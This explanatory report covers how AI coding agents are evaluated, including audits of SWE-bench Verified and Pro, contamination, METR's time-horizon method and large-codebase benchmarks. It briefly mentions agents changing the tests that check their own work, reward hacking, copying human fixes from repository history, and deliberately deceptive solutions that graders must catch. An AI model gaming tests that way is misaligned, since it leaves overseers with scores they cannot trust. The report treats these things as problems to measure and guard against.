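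The best reply to O'Reilly, which Welsh and Cherny imply, is that people outside the profession will make the extra software themselves. Earlier tools still needed someone who could program, and an agent may not. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, noting that FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL all came with promises that ordinary people would soon write their own programs, and "it never happened". They think the barrier was always judgment rather than syntax. A person who asks an agent for a program and never looks at the code, a practice known as vibe coding, can't replace an engineer who supervises the agent and is accountable for the result.

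By 1986, Brooks reported, office workers with spreadsheets and simple databases were routinely doing jobs that companies would once have commissioned as custom programs, and many of those workers could not write a program. Professional programming grew anyway. It could do so again, although agents can do much more of a programmer's work than a spreadsheet can. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* lists ways in which agents differ from FORTRAN's compiler, including that they guess at what an incomplete request means and may change the tests that check their own work. The guessing lets people who can't program use them, but the risk that they will change their tests is a good reason to keep a programmer involved.

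### Where the two views part

The table compares each side's forecasts, though not everyone on a side would accept all of its entries. Voss, for example, expects agents to review code but still expects demand for developers to hold up.

| Question | Programming shrinks to a specialist craft | Employers still need many programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Can agents finish large, loosely specified work? | Yes, within a few years, even in old and messy codebases. | Only after people have turned the loose request into a precise one and supplied what the code doesn't record. |
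| Can a company keep the result without close human review? | Yes. Automated review catches enough, and a few experts handle the rest. | No. Code that nobody understands decays as it changes, and someone must answer for it. |
| Does faster coding yield more delivered software? | Yes, roughly in step, once agents also review and release it. | Only in part, because deciding and checking still take people's time. |
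| How strongly does demand grow? | Too little to replace the lost work, or people outside the profession meet it. | Enough to keep the number of programmers steady or raise it. |
| Can beginners still enter? | Few can, because agents now do the simple tasks that trained them. | Yes, but they start by directing and checking agents, and some careers will suffer in the change. |

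## Fixing single issues: the scores and the audits of the tests

Few people still doubt that an agent can fix a single, clearly described bug. It is harder to say how reliably agents do it, because scores have risen so fast that people now question the tests. In 2026 OpenAI examined two of the most widely used tests and withdrew its support from both.

### SWE-bench, Verified and Pro

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 need a change of only one or two lines.

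Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro to be closer to the work companies pay for. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained repositories, including business applications and developer tools. They excluded trivial edits of up to ten lines. The average human fix changes 107 lines across four files, compared with about 33 lines in SWE-bench. They say a task may take a professional hours or days.

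They also tried to prevent contamination, which happens when a benchmark's tasks or answers end up in a model's training data. The 731 tasks in the public set and the 858 in a held-out set come from projects under licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected these licences to discourage AI companies from training on the code, though companies could still do so. Another 276 tasks, the commercial set, come from 18 codebases that Scale AI bought from start-ups and that had never been public.

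Many SWE-bench issues leave out something the hidden tests require, such as the exact warning in the scikit-learn case. For Pro, people therefore rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements and supplied the names of any new functions the tests call. In one task, the agent must add Google Books as a backup source of book data for Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalogue. The requirements include the name of the function that must fetch the data, and a rule that the software must log a warning and skip the results if a search returns two books for one ISBN.

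GPT-5 solved 25.9 per cent of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4 per cent without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions for using different names or interfaces. Some of it may also come from agents misjudging what the project needed, which is a real weakness, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. Either way, most of GPT-5's passes depended on a person having written down the details first.

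### How fast the scores rose

When SWE-bench came out in 2023, GPT-4 solved 1.7 per cent of its tasks and Claude 2 solved 4.8 per cent, according to the blog CodingFleet. The agent that fixed the pylint bug reached 12.5 per cent on the full set in 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score was 80.9 per cent in February 2026, up only six points in six months. Scores then rose sharply. R&D World (2026) lists 93.9 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 95.5 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists 96.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Some of the rise since 2023 comes from the switch to Verified, whose tasks are clearer than the originals.

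The rise on Pro was even faster. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best result on the public set went from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The starting figure exaggerates the climb because it comes from GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting, limited to 50 turns and two dollars per task. At the high setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9 per cent under the same limits, and 41.8 per cent on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, which allows most models 250 turns with no spending limit. So GPT-5 could have achieved about a third of the 57-point rise with more reasoning effort and looser limits.

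Scores have kept climbing since. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page that collects published results, gives 89.9 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026 and 93.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Both are averages of five attempts in Anthropic's own runs. On Scale's leaderboard, where Scale runs the models itself, the best score is 61.5 per cent, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The strongest models aren't on that leaderboard, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic inflated its figures. In September, the tool company Morph noted that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra had no entry there.

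### Why OpenAI gave up on Verified

Progress on Verified had slowed by early 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark were to blame for the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of these tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, even if every task outside the audit is sound. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

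The most common fault was a test that required specific details of the human fix. In another pylint task, a user wanted the project's diagram tool to read type hints, the notes in Python code on what kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers' fix happened to create a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, and the hidden tests import that function by name. An agent that solves the problem without creating a function with that name fails before any test runs.

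Other tests check for work that the description leaves out. One sympy pull request fixed three separate faults in a function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often made the fix they were asked for and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI had also noticed that GPT-5.2 was solving 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called edit_only that the task doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django added the parameter in about version 4.1, which the model could have learned from the published release notes.

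To find out how far this went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given each task's answer and had 15 turns to draw out details the models shouldn't have been able to give. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced the description and the human fix, including its line numbers. Claude repeated word for word a programmer's comment from the original code, and GPT-5.2-Chat reproduced a fix from a short hint. GPT-5 could have given away the answers itself, so OpenAI checked for leaks with another model and read the strongest cases by hand.

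All three had clearly seen some of the tasks. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so we don't know how many of the 500 tasks a typical model has memorised. It also found that models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, because they knew details missing from the description. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same and use Pro instead. It had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix from it.

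### Why OpenAI gave up on Pro

The recommendation lasted five months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited Pro's public set in three stages:

1. An automated filter read each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly faulty.
2. Agents built on Codex investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a truly missing requirement from one that a competent programmer would work out from the project's conventions. A researcher then made the final decision, and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the set.
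3. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion before they looked at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1 per cent.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers and the agents agreed on the type of fault in 74 per cent of cases. The faults were tests that were too strict, descriptions that omitted something the tests required, descriptions that pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour, and tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. The two reviews differed most on thin tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 per cent.

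Deng and colleagues had people rewrite the issues to prevent these same faults, strict tests and missing requirements. OpenAI attributes them to the original pull requests, which programmers write for colleagues who have followed the discussion. The tests in a pull request are meant to check that one change, not every possible solution.

The 30 per cent figure may be too low or too high. OpenAI reviewed only the tasks its filter had flagged, so it may have missed faults among the other 445. But the engineers saw only tasks already under suspicion, which may have made them more inclined to find something wrong. OpenAI also had something to gain from discrediting the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, scored 64.6 per cent on Pro, well behind Claude Mythos 5 at 80.3, though the two companies' best models were about level on Verified. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*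 (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI published its findings for both benchmarks without saying which tasks it considered faulty, so nobody outside can check its judgements.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied the answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. If the test's builders leave in the changes made after the issue, the agent can look up the human fix in the repository's history. Epoch AI deletes that later history before it runs Verified.

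### What broken tasks do to a score

Overly strict tests can lower a score by failing correct work, while tests that check too little can raise it by passing incomplete work. Memorised answers also raise the score, and they help most on tasks with overly strict tests.

If 30 per cent of Pro's tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70. The model that scored 80.3 must therefore have got at least ten points from broken tasks, which means it passed at least a third of them. The minimum is about eight points using the agents' count of broken tasks and about fourteen using the engineers' count.

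The sum shows only that ten points' worth of the agent's passes are poor evidence of skill, not that the work behind them was bad. An agent can pass an overly strict test honestly, by following the project's naming habits closely enough to choose the same name as the maintainers. It can also pass by remembering the fix. A fix that passes a thin test may be right or wrong.

The same calculation for Claude Fable 5.2 is more striking. If Anthropic ran the same public set, a score of 93 means at least 23 points came from broken tasks, so the model passed more than three quarters of them. Tests that check too little can't explain all of those passes, since even the engineers named them as the main fault in only 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. Fable 5.2 must also have passed many tasks whose tests or descriptions should have made a capable programmer fail. Similarly, a model that scores 96.2 per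 cent on Verified fails about 19 tasks, so it passes at least 63 of the 82 that OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. Either the models remember many of the solutions, or they are very good at guessing what maintainers would do, or OpenAI was too quick to call tasks broken.

The sum also gives a minimum for the share of sound tasks a model solved. Even if Fable 5.2 passed every broken task, it solved 63 of the 70 points' worth of sound ones, or 90 per cent. For the model that scored 80.3, the minimum is 72 per cent. GPT-5, with its larger budget, scored 41.8 in 2025, so it solved at most 60 per cent of the sound tasks, even if all its passes were on them. Models therefore got much better at the sound tasks in little more than a year, whichever broken tasks they passed.

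The sum can't rule out that models had memorised answers to the sound tasks too. The commercial set is a better guide to that, because its code was never public. In 2025 the best score on it was 17.8 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.1. Morph found that by September 2026 the best was 51.5 per cent, by Muse Spark 1.1. The 2025 runs probably had a tighter budget, which exaggerates the gain, but a bigger budget alone seems unlikely to nearly triple the score. The best score on the commercial set is still ten points below the best on Scale's public set.

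### Tests made from scratch

OpenAI concluded that experienced developers should write new benchmarks by hand. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, takes that approach. Its 113 tasks involve real projects in five programming languages, but people wrote the tasks and tests for the benchmark, so there is no existing pull request for a model to remember. One task is to let programs in ABS, a small programming language, take every second or third item when slicing a list. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the prompts are short, that the tests accept many different solutions, and that a solution takes about 5.5 times as much code as one on Pro.

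In mid-2026 GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE with 70 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 58 and Gemini 3 Flash with 5. On Pro, Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 69.2 per cent to 58.6. GPT-5.5 scored higher on DeepSWE than on Pro, even though its solutions are several times longer. One likely reason is that Pro's strict tests had been failing correct work by GPT-5.5, but the benchmarks also use different harnesses, which could explain some of the difference. Artificial Analysis has since replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its rankings.

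Newer tests leave agents more room to improve. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had practising engineers write 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects in 11 languages. The typical request is 148 words long and the typical solution changes 471 lines, so the agent has to work out much more for itself than on Pro. The graders give partial credit, but they fail work outright for certain faults, chosen to match what a maintainer would refuse to merge. Pigott also tested that each grader gives the reference solution full marks and an unchanged repository none. For nearly half the tasks, the grader also has to tell lazy or deliberately deceptive solutions from valid alternatives.

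In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 per cent on this test and GPT-6 Astra 63.7, a difference too small to be statistically significant. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its attempts. Pigott picked the final tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the scores are low partly by design and are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary work.

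Claude Fable 5.1's score depends heavily on the test. It scored 81.2 per cent on Pro and 46.5 per cent on ExpertCrowd-SWE. It led with 38.8 per cent on a test by the start-up Specific Labs, which uses private code licensed from companies. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes jobs such as getting billing right and migrating customers, where an agent has to learn one company's own rules. The test has only ten tasks, so the figure is very rough, but the private code makes memorisation unlikely. Claude Fable 5.2 has come out since and may do better. It scored 49.1 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, which instead tests whether a change is good enough to merge, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

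Keeping tasks private keeps models from memorising them but makes the scores harder to check. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1 per cent on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE but did not disclose what was in it. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard, including internal ones, to come with an audit trail showing how people reviewed the tasks, what unstated requirements the tests contain, what the builders did about leaks, and a separate score on the cleaner tasks. Pigott's compromise is to publish 24 tasks with their graders and results, and keep the other 76 private.

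## How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the size of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, which predicts agents' results well. A benchmark's solve rate is a poor guide to how big a task an agent can finish, because it depends on how hard the benchmark's builders made the tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the models of early 2025 almost always finished tasks that take people less than four minutes, but finished fewer than a tenth of those that take more than about four hours. METR suspected that agents could do most single steps but had more trouble completing a long series of them.

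METR uses such results to calculate an agent's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The time horizon is not how long an agent can work on its own, as some people assume from the name. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only half an hour for a task that takes a person two hours.

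### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can with the same instructions as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt can't dominate. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who tested the task.
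2. METR runs the agent six times on every task. A program scores each run, and people review any that look like reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the work.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It plots length on a logarithmic scale, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two.
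4. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The length at which it crosses 80 per cent is a stricter measure, the 80 per cent horizon.

The curve has a short formula:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half whatever the value of b. The odds of success (successes per failure) are (h/t)^b. If b is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. An 80 per cent success rate means four successes per failure, so when b is 1 the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours.

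Real agents' curves have been flatter than that. METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours and its 80 per cent horizon at 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a b of about 0.6. If the same curve held for very short tasks, its 99 per cent horizon would be about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because estimating them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

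The more useful horizon for a programmer depends on how easy the work is to check. If good tests will catch any failure, a programmer loses little by giving an agent a 12-hour task it may fail. If a failure could go unnoticed, the programmer needs much better odds of success. Trying again also helps less than a 50 per cent success rate suggests. On tasks of an hour and a half to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a second attempt helps only on those.

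Splitting up the work doesn't get round the limit either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. If a programmer does manage to cut a 40-hour job into ten four-hour pieces, and an agent has an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 per cent, unless somebody checks each piece before the next one builds on it.

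### From two seconds to a working week

The horizon has grown from seconds to days in seven years.

| Model | Year | 50 per cent horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
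| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | |

The GPT-2 figure comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's work. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information. The other figures are from version 1.1 of METR's estimates, released in January 2026. That version uses 228 tasks, up from 170 in the first version of March 2025, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

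How fast the horizon has doubled depends on the starting year and the version:

| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth in a year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Most of the difference between the versions came from changing the tasks. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two editions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the recent trend steeper. A different but equally reasonable set of tasks could have made it flatter.

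*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), an outside test of the method, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years may be an artifact of the time scale. The growth since then is harder to explain this way.

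The other check concerns the times people take to finish the tasks, which METR treats as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Allowing for people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

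### The 16-hour warning

A horizon is easy to estimate when an agent succeeds on some tasks and fails on many others, but as agents improved, they failed fewer of METR's tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Only a few tasks are long enough to show where an agent's success rate falls below half, and METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31 longest and estimated the times for the other 26. By then the tasks gave such imprecise measurements that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

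*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates in November 2026 and went beyond that limit. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The result is the working week in the table, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 16-hour warning applied to the older tasks, but the new figure still depends partly on guesses about how long people would take.

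Progress has been faster than people who follow it closely forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be under about 40 hours, roughly a working week. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, agents will have a 50 per cent chance of completing month-long tasks like METR's by the middle of 2027.

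### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether progress is speeding up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

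The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic keeps, modelled on one by Epoch AI that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't assess that guess properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

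Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra had no part in METR's assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Models become more capable through better methods and more computing power. Only the methods have sped up, so they would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Keeping up the pace takes still more labour as the easy ideas run out, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about twelve times.

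METR's conclusion is about "well-specified tasks", which limits what it means for programmers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that recent AI progress has sped up mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check an answer. That makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Progress may not have sped up as much in other work.

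### What agents finish inside OpenAI

Two weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI published figures on the research tasks its staff give to agents. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Results varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed on 75 per cent of tasks writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

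These results are far below what METR's horizon implies. GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of about 40 hours, should succeed on about 93 per cent of three-hour tasks if b is 1, and on about 83 per cent if b is 0.6. If OpenAI's staff were using agents about that good, their success rate was roughly half the predicted one. If b is 1, their results correspond to a horizon of about 2.4 hours, about a seventeenth of METR's figure.

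Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison with OpenAI's and Google's internal data. At 80 per cent success, horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons by converting scores on Epoch AI's index, which adds guesswork, but the gaps are too large for that to explain them fully.

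### Why the two measures differ

METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. They are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can score, partly to be fair to the people and agents who attempt them. A job at OpenAI may have a vague goal or depend on systems that other people are changing. METR found in its first study that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of scoring it automatically. For its November update, METR also tried work that takes more judgement by having models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports, however, that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such work in a year.

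Epoch AI ran a similar trial on tasks from its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two strongest on Epoch AI's index, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Some of that work isn't programming, so the trial is better evidence of the models' judgement than of their coding ability.

Success rates also depend on which tasks agents are given. METR gives every agent the same set, while OpenAI's figure covers whatever people decided to hand over. If a company handed over only the two kinds of work above, with three monitoring jobs for every piece of inference code, its agents would succeed about 66 per cent of the time, but with the proportions reversed they would succeed about 39 per cent of the time. People may also hand over harder jobs as they come to trust agents, which would hide some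 of the improvement between March and October. Or they may keep back the jobs they expect an agent to fail, in which case 46 per cent would overstate what agents can do.

Some of the gap comes from measuring time differently. METR's human times come from people who have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, the same job would take a newcomer far longer and count as a much longer task on METR's scale. An insider's advantage is the knowledge that Naur thought no documentation could hold. This difference probably can't explain the whole gap, though. A 40-hour horizon would fit a 46 per cent success rate only if a newcomer took about 47 hours on a job that takes an insider three.

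OpenAI's figure also counts a job as a failure if the agent finished it after a person corrected it, even though the agent may still have saved that person most of an afternoon. The 46 per cent is therefore a reasonable guide to how often people can leave an agent unsupervised, but it is a poor measure of how much the agent helps them.

The two measures are closer on the pace of change than on the level. With b at 1, the rise from 23 to 46 per cent in seven months means that the horizon on OpenAI's own work nearly tripled, doubling about every four and a half months. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months. If the gap stays around seventeenfold and both trends continue, agents will have even odds of finishing a week-long job from OpenAI's staff about fifteen to nineteen months after reaching the same odds on METR's tasks of that length, which would be in the first half of 2028. Amodei has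 forecast that AI will handle coding from end to end by February of that year. Naam's figures suggest a longer wait, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projected from METR's trend.

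## Large codebases and long chains of changes

METR's tasks are self-contained, but programmers often change systems too large for anyone to read in full, or build on code that has already been changed many times. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 cover these kinds of work, and agents score far lower on them than on single issues. Claude Opus 5 solves 96 per cent of SWE-bench Verified but finished 14 per cent of a set of major changes to very large systems. On chains of dependent changes, the best of nine newer models finished 18.5 per cent.

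### Major changes to very large systems

Open-source projects such as Python and Kubernetes (which manages programs running on many computers) decide on major changes through written proposals. A proposal explains what the change should do and why, and gives the high-level design, leaving developers to work out how to fit it into the existing code. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 proposals from 29 projects, along with the pull request that implemented each one. The agent gets the proposal and the code from before the change, and has up to six hours to make the change.

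Peng and colleagues separate two kinds of difficulty. Perception complexity is the difficulty of working out, from a statement of intent, which parts of a system have to change and how they fit together. Implementation complexity is the difficulty of then writing code that works and breaks nothing else. Fixing a tricky bug in a known function has high implementation complexity but low perception complexity. Most benchmarks keep perception complexity low because their task descriptions name the functions to write or describe a local fault. The proposals in LoLBench mention only 7 per cent of the classes (named units of code) that the human solution touched, compared with 32 per cent for the tasks in DeepSWE.

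The changes are also much bigger than in earlier benchmarks. These are averages, by Peng and colleagues' count:

| Benchmark | Lines in the codebase | Lines the human solution changed | Files it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 254,000 | 38 | 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 270,000 | 300 | 7 |
| DeepSWE | 67,000 | 1,670 | 12 |
| LoLBench | 2,394,000 | 5,499 | 65 |

They count every line a pull request adds or removes, which probably explains why their figure for Pro is higher than Deng and colleagues' 107. A few very large changes raise the LoLBench average, but the median solution there still changes 2,774 lines.

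Hidden tests determine the grade, as on SWE-bench, but the tests of new behaviour use only a program's public interfaces, so an agent can structure its code differently from the maintainers. This avoids the fault in the pylint task, whose tests imported a function by name. To check for gaps in the tests, Peng and colleagues produced 1,688 deliberately wrong solutions, each breaking something the proposal requires. The projects' own tests caught 61 per cent of them. After Peng and colleagues added 754 tests, the suite caught 96 per cent.

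They then ran 28 combinations of six models and five harnesses. Claude Opus 5 solved the most, 14 per cent, in both Claude Code and a simpler harness called mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 3 to 5 per cent depending on the harness, and the median combination solved 2 per cent. Agents did make partial progress, and in Claude Code, Opus 5 passed 53 per cent of the tests of new behaviour and fully implemented 26 per cent of the proposals' testable sections.

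Each combination had one attempt per task, so luck alone could put the measured success rate several points above or below a true rate of 14 per cent. There is also no human baseline. People made all 100 changes, but after long public discussion and with colleagues to review the code. A single programmer with six hours and one attempt would probably fail most of them too. In Claude Code, Opus 5 took 58 minutes and cost about $15 per task, or roughly $110 per success. That is cheap for a change of thousands of lines, but someone still has to identify the roughly one attempt in seven that works.

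### A new parser for Python

One of the proposals replaces Python's parser, which reads a program's text and works out its structure. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, wrote the proposal with Pablo Galindo Salgado and Lysandros Nikolaou. The old parser chose between grammar rules by looking only at the next word or symbol, so it couldn't handle some sensible ways of writing code. For example, a programmer who opened several files in one statement couldn't put the list in brackets and spread it over several lines, because an opening bracket can also start an ordinary expression and the parser couldn't tell the two apart. The new parser tries the possible rules in order and goes back if one fails.

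The proposal defines the notation for grammar rules, makes the new parser the default, and requires a command-line switch that brings the old one back. The copy that agents receive also lists the modules and functions that outside code will call. The proposal does not specify where the new parser connects to the rest of CPython, the standard version of Python, which has about 1.3 million lines of code. Every feature that takes in Python code must use whichever parser the switch selects and keep working. So besides writing the parser and the program that generates it from the grammar, a developer must find these connections and decide how to join the new parts to the old.

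This parser has been part of Python for years, and models may well have seen its code in training. Peng and colleagues cut off internet access during the runs, but a model could still reproduce code from its training data. In Claude Code, Opus 5 solved 8 of the 25 tasks from Python projects and 6 of the other 75. Recall of training code could explain part of that difference, though models also see a great deal of Python in general. No agent solved any of the four TypeScript tasks.

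### Finding the code that has to change

Before their first round of repairs, agents spent 60 per cent of their steps looking for the right code. Peng and colleagues compared the files each agent opened and edited with the existing files that the human solution changed. Of the files that agents edited, 65 to 80 per cent were also changed in the human solution. But agents edited only 37 to 65 per cent of the files that the humans had changed, and only 21 to 53 per cent of the functions.

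Some agents opened up to 86 per cent of the necessary files, but none edited more than 65 per cent of them, so agents sometimes read a file that had to change without editing it. Naur thought that programmers who hold the theory of a program can see where a requested change belongs, and this is the ability that agents most clearly lack here. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because a sound solution with a different design might leave some of those files untouched. The same problem affects the failure analysis, which attributes about a third of failures to changing some of the necessary modules and missing others, because it applies that label to agents that edited only some of the files in the human solution.

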